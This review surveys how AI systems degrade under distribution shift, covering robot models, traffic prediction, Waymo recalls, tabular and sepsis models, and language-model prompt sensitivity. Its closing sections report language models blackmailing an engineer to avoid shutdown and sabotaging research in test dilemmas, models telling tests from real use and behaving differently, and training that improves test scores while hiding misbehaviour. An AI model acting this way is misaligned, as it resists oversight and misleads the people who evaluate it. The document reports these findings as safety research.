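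w²VLA also did best when the models had to apply a learned skill to a different object. On a real robot, Tsagkas and colleagues taught three models to rotate a carrot and to move a banana backwards, then asked them to rotate the banana. They repeated this with three other pairs of skills and objects. All three models scored between 94% and 96% on the pairs they had learned. On the swapped pairs, w²VLA scored 92% and π0.5 scored 38%. π0.5 usually went to the right object but then did what it had learned to do with that object, so it was using the object as a shortcut for choosing the skill.

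Robot models usually learn movements in coordinates fixed to the robot's base. In *One View, One Action*, Liu, Zhai and colleagues (2026) addressed the camera problem by also training their model to predict each movement in each camera's coordinates. Its success rate was 75.4% with changed cameras and 88.4% with changed starting poses, compared with 66.2% and 67.2% for π0.5, which they retrained themselves. A version that needs less computation because it drops the extra predictions after training reached 78.4% and 81.2%.

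Comparing these gains is more reliable within one paper than between papers. π0.5 scores 66.2% with changed cameras in Liu and colleagues' tests but 75.4% in the comparison in *ΔWAM*. An older model, π0, appears twice in that comparison, with 13.8% and, after a rerun, 61.0%.

Results can also differ between benchmarks. RoboTwin 2.0-Plus applies the same seven changes to tasks for two-armed robots. On this benchmark, ΔWAM scored 92.2% in the original setting and 91.3% with a changed layout, the condition where it had scored lowest on LIBERO-Plus. Changed cameras were still a problem, reducing its score to 19.1%.

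Simulation may also understate some losses. Changed lighting did not lower π0.5's score on LIBERO-Plus, but its average progress score fell from 0.73 to 0.10 when a real robot had to move ingredients under green light. This is weak evidence, because there were only three trials per condition. Liu and colleagues ran 60 trials per model on a real arm with moved cameras or new starting poses. Their model succeeded in 58.3% of trials and π0.5 in 28.3%, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Under familiar conditions the two had scored 77.5% and 72.5%, but on a larger set of tasks, so the loss can't be calculated by subtracting one pair of figures from the other.

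### Changes during a task

LIBERO-Plus makes each change before the robot starts. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* tests 17 models on eight tasks and compares 22 such fixed shifts with 20 changes made while the robot is working, such as an object that moves, a camera that fails or a grip that slips. Fixed shifts lowered average success by 25 to 42 points, depending on the model, and changes during the task lowered it by 17 to 33 points.

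The same change can have very different effects depending on when it happens. LingBot-VA, the best model in the original setting, succeeded in 56.7% of attempts when the target location for the object moved before the task began, but in 29.2% when it moved during the task. When the camera moved instead, the model succeeded in 6.3% of attempts if the move came before the task and 60.8% if it came during the task. Perhaps the robot had already finished the hardest part by the time the camera moved.

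Among the best models, scores in the original setting are weak predictors of performance when conditions change. Five models scored between 97.1% and 98.5% in the original setting, but between 64.6% and 81.8% when conditions changed during the task. One fixed change to how the robot executes its commands reduced 15 of the 17 models to 5% or less, while the other two, X-VLA and LingBot-VA, scored 71.7% and 86.7%.

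In the same benchmark, extra training on the variations in LIBERO-Plus did not noticeably help OpenVLA-OFT handle a different set of changes. The version with this training averaged 59.2% under fixed shifts, compared with 59.3% for a similar version without it.

### Predicting traffic

A driverless car plans its route using predictions of where vehicles and people will be a few seconds later. Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, measured how such predictions suffer under shift without collecting new data. They took about 45,000 traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, and divided them in four ways. One was a random split. In each of the others, they trained models on ordinary scenes and tested them on an unusual part of the data:

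- Scenes with the most road users that have no bearing on what the car should do. The researchers deleted these road users from the test scenes, which ideally would change nothing.
- The scenes with the highest risk for the car.
- Scenes with unusual road layouts.

The table shows the average change between familiar and held-out scenes across five neural networks. Four differ in size, and the fifth is a simple one that sees only the car's own past path. Each network makes several guesses, and the position error is the distance between the best guess and the true final position. A predicted path counts as a collision if it comes within 25 centimetres of another road user's real path.

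| Held-out scenes | Position error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.6% | −0.2% |
| Irrelevant road users deleted | +21.1% | −21.9% |
| High risk | +10.9% | +25.6% |
| Unusual road layouts | +13.0% | −5.4% |

Of the three shifts, the high-risk scenes did the least harm as measured by position errors, but they were the only ones where collisions became more frequent. Collisions fell after the deletions, possibly just because there were fewer road users left to hit.

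The percentages reflect both how unfamiliar the held-out scenes are and how hard they are for any model. The unusual layouts were mostly long, straight roads. The simple network's position error fell by 4.5% on them, which suggests they were easier, yet the errors of the other four models rose by 8% to 37%. Those four therefore probably lost more from unfamiliarity than the average suggests. Risky scenes, by contrast, may be difficult even for a model that has trained on many of them.

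Navarro and colleagues measured stability by comparing each network's errors with its own errors under the random split. The simple network was the most stable, although it was by far the least accurate, and AutoBot was the least stable. On risky scenes, AutoBot's collision rate rose by 45%, more than that of any other network, but only from 2.2% to 3.2%. Wayformer, the best at predicting positions, reached 6.6%. For a buyer worried about collisions, AutoBot is the better choice despite its larger relative loss. The researchers trained each network only once per split, so small differences may be due to chance.

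### Driverless cars on public roads

Waymo wrote in *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) that its cars handled rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures, and that it was still working on snow. WJR's *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (November 2026) reported that Waymo and Tesla were bringing their driverless taxis to Detroit, where snow and ice are common.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the American road safety regulator, the car detected the water, slowed down and kept going, so the failure was in the decision to continue, not in the sensors. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. Its interim remedy was to keep them away from places and times with a higher risk of flooding on fast roads, which reduced the danger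 without changing how the system responded to water.

Road works repeatedly caused trouble for Waymo's driverless cars. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which cars drove past signs closing a ramp, and seven on one day in May in the San Francisco Bay Area in which cars drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo updated the software in June. In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred its cars from freeways. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the department did so because three cars had entered restricted construction zones and another had tried to get past a police car that was slowing traffic. Days later, Waymo issued two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for traffic that people direct by hand. They covered all 4,488 of its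 driverless vehicles, according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

A change in the software, rather than in the surroundings, caused the problem with school buses. American drivers must wait while a school bus shows flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's cars stopped for such buses but sometimes drove on too early because the software classified them as being in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle. The feature for clearing the way was older, but it caused this error only after an update in August 2025 changed how the system predicted the behaviour of other road users. A test of the old version would not have found the fault, even with the same buses on the same streets.

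Waymo installed a correction in all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November 2025. A week later, the regulator's email to Waymo, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), mentioned 19 incidents documented by the school district in Austin, Texas.

Incidents continued in 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by federal accident investigators, describes one on 12 January. The car stopped and sent a remote assistant a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past while children were boarding. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash. The software requested help when it was needed, but the system as a whole, including the assistant, still failed.

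In November 2026, the regulator began to examine whether the correction had worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents happened after the correction. That alone does not show that it failed, because the period after it was much longer than the period before. The recall filings list events but not how many school buses, floods or closed lanes the cars encountered, so nobody can use them to calculate a performance loss like those measured in simulation.

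### Tables and hospital records

Gardner and colleagues tested boosted decision trees, a strong standard method, on their 15 tabular tasks. The loss of accuracy ranged from 1.25 percentage points, for predicting income in a new region, to 34.49 points, for predicting whether pupils at new schools would answer their next question correctly. They included only tasks with a statistically significant performance gap, so the results don't show how common such losses are.

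Foundation models for tables have since become competitive with such trees. They receive the labelled rows as part of their input and predict the labels of new rows without further training. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of them on three of the 15 tasks. The AUC fell by 0.003 to 0.060 in most cases, although a few models did slightly better on the shifted data. The losses were largest for predicting high levels of lead in children's blood, where the training and test households differed in poverty, and smallest for predicting who votes in a new region.

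The models that Loza and colleagues class as trained on real tables had the highest average AUC on the shifted data but also lost the most AUC on average, 0.019, compared with 0.012 for models trained on synthetic tables. They still scored higher after the shift because they had started higher. The grouping is rough, since it counts TabFM as trained on real tables although the paper describes its training data as synthetic.

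The small losses do not show that foundation models have solved the problem. On the loan repayment task, Gardner and colleagues' trees lost 22.58 points of accuracy, while the foundation models lost at most 0.06 in AUC. These losses are not directly comparable, because the task was built around a change in how often people repay, which can lower accuracy without changing the AUC. The original setting also had only 278 test rows for this task, so an AUC of about 0.72 has a standard error of roughly 0.03, which is larger than many of the reported gaps.

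A well-known case of a model performing worse outside its developer's tests comes from hospital records, which are also tabular data. Epic, whose record software many American hospitals use, supplied a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it in 2021 on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model raised alerts in 18% of all stays but missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. Part of the gap in AUC may come from Wong and colleagues defining sepsis differently from Epic.

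Later studies point to two further causes. In 2023, Lyons and colleagues found that the model's performance varied considerably among nine hospitals in one network and was worse where sepsis was more common. In 2024, Kamran and colleagues counted only scores from before doctors began acting on a suspicion of sepsis, and the model then did about as well as chance. It had relied partly on signs that doctors were already worried, which can improve its measured performance in any hospital's records without giving an earlier warning. By then, Epic had released a revised version and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it.

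### Which gaps have narrowed

Robot models offer the clearest comparison over time, because researchers have repeatedly tested them under the same seven changes. Between 2025 and 2026, the best reported success rate rose from 50% to 96% for changed starting poses and from 79% to 96% for noise, but only from 66% to 78% for changed cameras and from 77% to 86% for changed layouts. Different models set these records, and a model that leads on one change can be among the weakest on another. An average over all the changes would therefore be of little use to a factory unless it expected the same mixture. For a factory whose cameras never move but whose parts arrive in new places, the layout figure matters most, though a test on its own robot would matter more.

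## How sensitive are language models and agents to wording, surrounding text and tools?

A language model's answer can change with any of the text in its input, including the labels and line breaks around a question, much as a robot's behavior can change with its cameras and lighting. Rewording a question without changing its meaning is a covariate shift, because the input changes but the correct answer stays the same.

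*Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent, lists changes that often should not affect a model's answer, such as a paraphrase, a longer prompt, a misleading cue or irrelevant facts about the user. The survey *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) notes that newer models may not need the carefully chosen examples that GPT-3 did, but can still be sensitive to phrasing, the requested output format and the available tools.

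### Formats, and how researchers score the answers

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied only formatting details of prompts, such as capital letters, the punctuation after a label and the numbering of answer options. For each of 53 tasks, they measured the spread in accuracy between the best and worst formats. The median spread over ten random formats was 7.5 percentage points, but the largest they found, with LLaMA-2-13B, was 76 points. Which model scored higher could also depend on the format. When LLaMA-2-13B and the larger LLaMA-2-70B differed by at least 2 points in one format, the model that was behind led by at least 2 points in another format 14% of the time.

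Part of these gaps may come from the scoring. Automatic scoring often compares the probabilities a model gives to the listed options, or searches its answer for an exact string, so it can mark a correct answer wrong if it comes in an unexpected form. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. On a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 under the usual scoring ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a second language model judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one, Gemma-2 averaged 90% and the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. The two methods gave similar results on mathematics problems, where the automatic scoring already recognised equivalent expressions.

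Sclar and colleagues scored models mainly by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, one of the methods that Hua and colleagues criticise. The 76 points are therefore a poor guide to how often a user would have received a wrong answer. But this kind of scoring can also hide sensitivity. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, points out that a model is marked correct as long as the correct option stays slightly more probable than the others, even if the model would write something quite different when answering freely.

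Hua and colleagues conclude that the way researchers score answers, rather than any weakness of the models, may explain most of the reported sensitivity. Their own check by human annotators supports a weaker conclusion. The annotators checked the answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks under all 12 templates. The answers were all correct or all incorrect for 73% of the questions, while correctness depended on the template for the other 27%. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it depended on the template for 48%. Average accuracy can stay almost the same while many individual answers change, if about as many become right as become wrong.

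### Irrelevant text before the question

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, measured these hidden changes by putting meaningless text in front of questions. They used ten contexts, each containing 10,000 tokens of random letter strings (a token is a word or part of a word). The questions came from four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects), GPQA-Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) and SimpleQA (short facts). Each model answered every question 20 times without added text and 20 times with it, twice per context. The models answered with reasoning off or at the lowest available setting.

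Let s_i0 be the probability that a model answers question i correctly without added text, and s_ij the probability after context j. With M contexts and N questions, the change for question i and the instability of the model are

Δ_i = (1/M) Σ_j s_ij − s_i0

instability = (1/N) Σ_i |Δ_i|

Suppose the probability of a correct answer falls from 0.9 to 0.5 on one question and rises from 0.4 to 0.8 on another. The mean change is zero, but the instability is 0.4. Worst-tail degradation is the average drop in this probability over the tenth of the questions where it drops most. Instability and worst-tail degradation both average over the ten contexts first, so they miss cases where one context raises the probability for a question and another lowers it by the same amount.

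Chance alone produces some apparent instability. If a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, two batches of 20 answers will differ by about 12.5 points on average even if the added text has no effect. Zhang and colleagues estimated this noise by drawing simulated "before" and "after" batches from the answers given without added text, and subtracted it from their results. The correction is rough. For the model gpt-oss-120b on GPQA-Diamond, the corrected instability was 1.2 points, although mean accuracy had changed by 2.1 points. Instability is the average size of the changes regardless of direction, so its true value can't be smaller than the change in mean accuracy, and the correction probably removed too much.

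The table shows corrected results on GPQA-Diamond for five of the eight models, in percentage points except for the accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy without added text | Mean change | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 63.8% | +0.6 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.1% | −0.8 | 6.2 | 21.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.0% | −0.2 | 3.0 | 7.7 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 50.7% | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
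| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 57.2% | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

Across all four benchmarks, GPT-5.5's average accuracy never changed by more than 0.9 points, while its instability ranged from 1.4 to 4.9. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the highest instability, 13.6, but its average also rose by 8.5 points. Mistral-Large-3 is a better example of change hidden by the average. Its average fell by only 3 points, but on the worst-affected tenth of the questions it lost nearly half or more of its correct answers, depending on its starting accuracy.

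The effects of added text were concentrated in a few questions, which differed between models. On MMLU-Pro, one model's changes were on average uncorrelated with another's, so a developer cannot find the affected questions by testing a different model. A model's own uncertainty is a better guide, because results tended to change more on questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong without added text. However, the correlation was modest (0.21), and uncertainty did not predict whether the added text would help or hurt.

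Zhang and colleagues also tested more natural text than random letters, and found similar instability with random web pages and with earlier, unrelated questions and answers. The earlier questions caused the most instability, perhaps because they look most like the task. The length of the added text also mattered, though even ten tokens of random letters had some effect. For GPT-5.4, the changes caused by ten tokens had almost no correlation (0.08) with those caused by 10,000, so tests with short contexts are of little use for predicting which questions will fail after long ones.

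### Typos, padding and paraphrases

People also write the same question in different ways. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered questions from existing benchmarks without changing the correct answers. They added typos and spacing errors, padded prompts with quotation marks or blank lines, inserted text such as a persona or an emotional phrase, and had GPT-4o paraphrase the questions. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy models lost under the most harmful change of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

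| Model | Typos, spacing, missing words | Padding | Added text | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Errors within words hurt every model. Padding seriously hurt mainly some of the open-weight models, and paraphrases did little harm except to GPT-5. Romanou and colleagues warn that the paraphrase results may overstate the models' robustness, because language models tend to paraphrase in more standard wording than people do.

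A single change altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. The ranking changes even if only two neighbours with nearly equal scores swap places, so rank correlations between the original and altered tests are a better measure of the effect. Without worked examples in the prompt, these correlations were about 0.9 for split words or extra spaces around punctuation but as low as 0.63 for some kinds of padding.

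*Brittlebench* also divides the variance in a model's results into a part due to the questions and a part due to their wording. Suppose a model answers one question correctly in all four wordings and another in two of the four. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the total variance is 0.1875. The variance within questions is 0 for the first and 0.25 for the second, or 0.125 on average, so wording accounts for two-thirds of the total. Wording accounted for about half of the variance for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. These shares are upper limits, because each model answered each version only once and some answers would have changed if the same wording had been repeated.

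A test like this is only fair if the new wording keeps the meaning. Software that measures how similar two sentences are can give a high score to "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain", which have opposite meanings. In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) therefore kept a rewording only if a second program judged that each version implied the other. A language model and a clinical expert then checked the rewordings. The team tested 16 open models on medical questions. Models with extra medical training did not consistently give more stable answers than general ones, and a model's stated confidence was only weakly related to how stable its answers were.

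### Agents and their tools

An agent's prompt also contains the names and descriptions of its tools, and every tool it uses returns more text. The engineers who maintain these tools may rename a field or change a date format without thinking of the agent.

Rabanser and colleagues, whose capped accuracy ratio appeared earlier, measure robustness as one of four dimensions of an agent's reliability. Rabanser and colleagues use 12 measures in all:

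- Consistency: whether repeated runs of the same task succeed equally often, take similar steps and use similar resources.
- Robustness: whether accuracy holds up when tools fail, interfaces change or someone rewords the instructions.
- Predictability: whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results and separates successes from failures.
- Safety: how often the agent breaks rules and how serious the consequences are.

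Their overall score averages the first three. They report safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster. They measure consistency of outcomes by averaging (2p − 1)² over the tasks, where p is the success rate on each task. An agent that succeeds in four of five runs scores 0.36 on that task, while one that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. This measure, like the drop in accuracy, therefore needs to be paired with a minimum performance requirement.

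Researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general research tasks and 26 customer service tasks. In one set of runs, tools failed with a probability of 20%, and in another, the names and data formats of the tool interfaces were changed. Most models did nearly as well in these runs as under normal conditions. Paraphrased instructions caused larger differences between models, though the newest ones were generally somewhat better.

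Rabanser and colleagues find it odd that agents handle technical faults better than changes in wording. This may be because a failed tool usually returns an error message, so the agent can try again, but nothing alerts it to a misunderstood instruction. Paraphrases were mostly harmless in *Brittlebench*, perhaps because multiple-choice questions list the possible answers, whereas an agent that misreads a request can take many wrong steps before anyone notices.

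Rabanser and colleagues' good results with changed interfaces cover only the changes they tried. In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) found that a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, did worse mostly when irrelevant tools were added to its list. New descriptions or input formats alone did less harm. Chattopadhyay and colleagues added a program that checks each tool request and returns invalid ones to the model for correction. On two tests, this repaired 19 of 22 and 33 of 45 failures caused by the changes, without retraining the model.

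An agent can also succeed by remembering a tool's name from training instead of reading its description. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) tests for this shortcut by replacing each name with a synonym, such as "find" for "search", and returning an error if the agent uses the old name. Several reviewers check that the new name makes the task neither easier nor harder.

### Right every time

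A user who relies on a system for routine work needs it to succeed on each version of a task, every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google DeepMind, tests this with 136 families of four closely related prompts. The tasks are easy for most people, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

Each model answered every prompt six times. The family score is the probability that four answers drawn at random from the six for each prompt are all correct, across all four prompts. This is very strict, since a model that gives 23 correct answers out of 24 scores only 33%. For the prompt with the error, four random draws avoid the wrong answer only a third of the time.

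| Model | Accuracy of single answers | Family score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

Some of the fall comes simply from requiring many correct answers in a row. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were independent and equally likely on every prompt, it would get 16 answers in a row right about 70% of the time. It did much better because its errors were concentrated in a few prompts.

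The family score only partly measures sensitivity to wording. The variants may rename objects, reorder clauses or change a picture, and the correct answer can change with them. More than half of the prompts include an image, and about three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading an image. The developers also kept only prompts that at least one model had failed, so the benchmark does not show how often models fail at easy tasks in general.

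The pattern of errors suggests that some variants were simply harder than others. Among the top 12 models, most families with any failure had only one prompt that caused failures, so the models could usually do that kind of task. Different models often failed on the same prompt, and in one family 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. These shared failures differ from the model-specific changes that Zhang and colleagues found.

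### Do newer models and more reasoning help?

Sensitivity to wording seems to fall as models improve. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that larger models are less sensitive than smaller ones in the same series, and that models trained to follow instructions are less sensitive than the same models before that training. Putting one worked example in the prompt also reduced sensitivity substantially.

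Training a model to follow instructions may make it more sensitive to irrelevant text. Zhang and colleagues compared versions of Google's Gemma 4 12B with and without this training on multiple-choice questions. The trained version answered 78.5% correctly, compared with 58.5% for the other, but its worst-tail degradation was 40.7 points instead of 24.5. This may be partly because a more accurate model has more correct answers to lose. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a model with a better score will also be steadier.

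Reasoning before answering reduced the effect of irrelevant text. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to reason step by step, its worst-tail degradation on MMLU-Pro fell from 19.7 to 6.4 points. The drop was smaller on SimpleQA, from 11.8 to 7.6, perhaps because reasoning cannot easily supply a fact the model fails to recall. For GPT-5.4, a little reasoning brought a large improvement, but raising the effort from medium to high did not reduce worst-tail degradation further.

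Kelly and colleagues also found that the benefit of reasoning depended on the kind of task. Increasing reasoning effort from low to high raised Gemini 4 Carbon's family score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. The benefit was also small for typos, missing words and extra spaces. In tests by Romanou and colleagues, step-by-step reasoning reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average loss from 2.79 to 2.38 points. Reasoning can correct a calculation error, but it may not help a model that has misread the question or the picture, because the model may keep reasoning from that misreading.

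### Training models to ignore the wording

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, propose an explanation for why wording matters. An image classifier gradually brings pictures of the same kind closer together in its internal representation. In the language models they studied, prompts with the same meaning moved further apart from layer to layer. To a first approximation, the effect on the log probability of the next token has an upper limit:

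|change in log probability| ≤ (size of the gradient) × (distance between the two representations)

The gradient describes how strongly the output responds to small changes in the representation. A large distance therefore allows a large effect but does not prove that one occurs. The comparison with image classifiers is also uneven, because Liu and Chu scaled the classifier's representations to equal length but not those of the language models. The language models had at most 4 billion parameters, far fewer than current leading ones.

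An obvious way to make a model less sensitive to wording is to train it on several wordings of each task, but Sadrieh found that the parameter adjustments calculated for different wordings partly conflict. In the small model Llama 3.2-1B, at least two wordings produced adjustments in opposite directions for 57% of the parameters, and averaging across wordings cancelled about a fifth of the total adjustment.

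Sadrieh's method Prompt-TIES drops the smallest adjustments, finds the prevailing direction for each parameter, and averages only the adjustments that agree with it. On two small models, Prompt-TIES and a related method roughly halved how much an example's score varied between wordings. Training on a mix of wordings usually gave higher accuracy but did not reliably reduce this variation.

The advantage disappeared with two models of 8 billion parameters. Sadrieh had trained these with LoRA, which saves computation by adjusting only a small set of added parameters, and suspects that the method does not work well with LoRA. These models were also larger, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of LoRA from that of size. Size mattered more than the training method, since the larger models varied much less between wordings whichever method Sadrieh used.

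On average, 54% of the variation came from how a particular wording combined with a particular example. No single wording was best for every example, so better prompt writing would not have removed most of the variation. Training can reduce this kind of variation without making the answers right. Sadrieh examined six examples on which ordinary training had produced especially variable answers. After training with Prompt-TIES, the model gave the same answer under every wording for four of them, but one of those four answers was wrong.

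## Do trained goals and safety behaviour carry over to new situations?

Most of the failures described so far are losses of skill, such as a classifier that misreads X-rays from a new hospital. A system that takes actions can also keep its skill in a new environment but use it to pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this, using agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to get more of it. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent trained on a reward R still acts competently in a new environment but appears to optimise a different reward R′, and so gets little of R.

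### The coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, the player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, and the agent learned to get there reliably. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, usually ignoring the coin.

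The success rate alone can hide this failure. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, and the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. An agent running to the right touches many coins in passing, and the small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

"Get the coin" and "go to the right" earned the same reward in every training level, which is the same underspecification as with the cows that always stood on grass. The training levels varied greatly in their obstacles, but this didn't help because the coin's position never changed. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to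 find them anywhere. A maze game needed more variation. The agent had to reach a piece of cheese in the top right corner, and it kept heading for the corner until the researchers had spread the cheese over quite a large area.

Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a substitute goal if it is simpler than the intended one or brings more frequent feedback. In another of their games, the agent earned rewards only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys. When there were more keys than chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys, though half were useless. An agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. The reward contained no information about whether colour or shape mattered. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and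 Young (2026) studied more than 100 training sequences and more than 250 new environments, and found that salient features drive how agents generalise.

Telling a wrong goal from plain incompetence requires a comparison of two explanations for the agent's path τ:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ|R) η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ|d) η(d)

Langosco and colleagues compare two probabilities for the path an agent takes. The first, p_agt, is the probability of the path if the agent is pursuing some reward R, averaged over possible rewards with prior weights η(R). The second, p_dev, is its probability if the agent is merely following some fixed rule d for choosing actions. They call it goal misgeneralisation when the agent's reward is low but p_agt is larger than p_dev. In a small grid world, this test gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent heading for the goal's old position was goal-directed, compared with 0.07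 for one that had memorised a route and got stuck. The calculation is impractical in large environments. It is also based only on behaviour, so "goal" here implies nothing about what the agent wants or understands.

### Safety training in language models

Developers train language models to behave well in some situations and then release them into many others. In 2025, the AI company Anthropic reported that models from several developers sometimes did serious harm in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces this behaviour in Anthropic's Claude 4 models largely to a gap in their safety training. The training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, while the dilemmas required the model to act as an agent with tools.

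Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 several kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved, on average, in tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning added | about 30 million | about 3% |
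| The same, on a larger scale | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

In the last row, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, which is quite unlike the test. This training still matched the best result from training on dilemmas like those in the test, with about a twenty-eighth of the text. The model trained on advice also did best on a separate automated audit of many kinds of misbehaviour, where training on dilemmas like those in the test brought no improvement. Training on such dilemmas therefore makes the test less useful, because the score improves while much of the misbehaviour the test should reveal remains.

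A model had rewritten each piece of advice to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this step, misbehaviour was 19%, only slightly lower than with no extra training, so being unlike the test was not enough to make the advice work. Kutasov and colleagues think explanations of why an action is right carry over better than examples of right actions. The second and third rows of the table support this, since the model behaved well in both sets of examples and the main difference was the reasoning.

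Training on documents about the constitution and on stories of admirable AI systems also helped, reducing the rate of blackmail in one experiment from 65% to 19%. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that such documents can determine what a model learns from later examples. Two models trained on the same examples of good behaviour adopted different values when they had first trained on different documents. This can happen because examples of good behaviour, like the CoinRun levels, fit more than one general rule.

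Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is less hopeful about work at the same company, writing that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues' training on test-like dilemmas is an example of the problem Lindsey describes, and their more successful methods show only that it can sometimes be avoided. They experimented mainly on Anthropic's smaller models and warn that their tests cover a limited set of situations.

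### When a model can tell a test from real use

A further difficulty is that the model may recognise the test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the cases it treats as tests and 10% of those it treats as real. It recognises 90% of tests, and mistakes 10% of real tasks for tests. The tests will then show misbehaviour in 2.8% of cases, but the rate in real use will be 9.2%. In general, if tests and real tasks are otherwise alike,

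rate in use − rate in tests = (r − m) × (b_real − b_test)

where r is the share of tests that the model recognises, m is the share of real tasks that it mistakes for tests, and b_real and b_test are the rates of misbehaviour under each belief. Recognition does no harm if the model behaves the same way under both beliefs, so researchers need to measure both factors.

Models can now tell tests from real conversations at well above chance. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records of tests and real conversations and asked which were which. The AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model scored highest. The researchers treat these figures as an upper limit on what the models would notice without being asked. The real conversations came from public sources, which may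 differ from what a company's users write.

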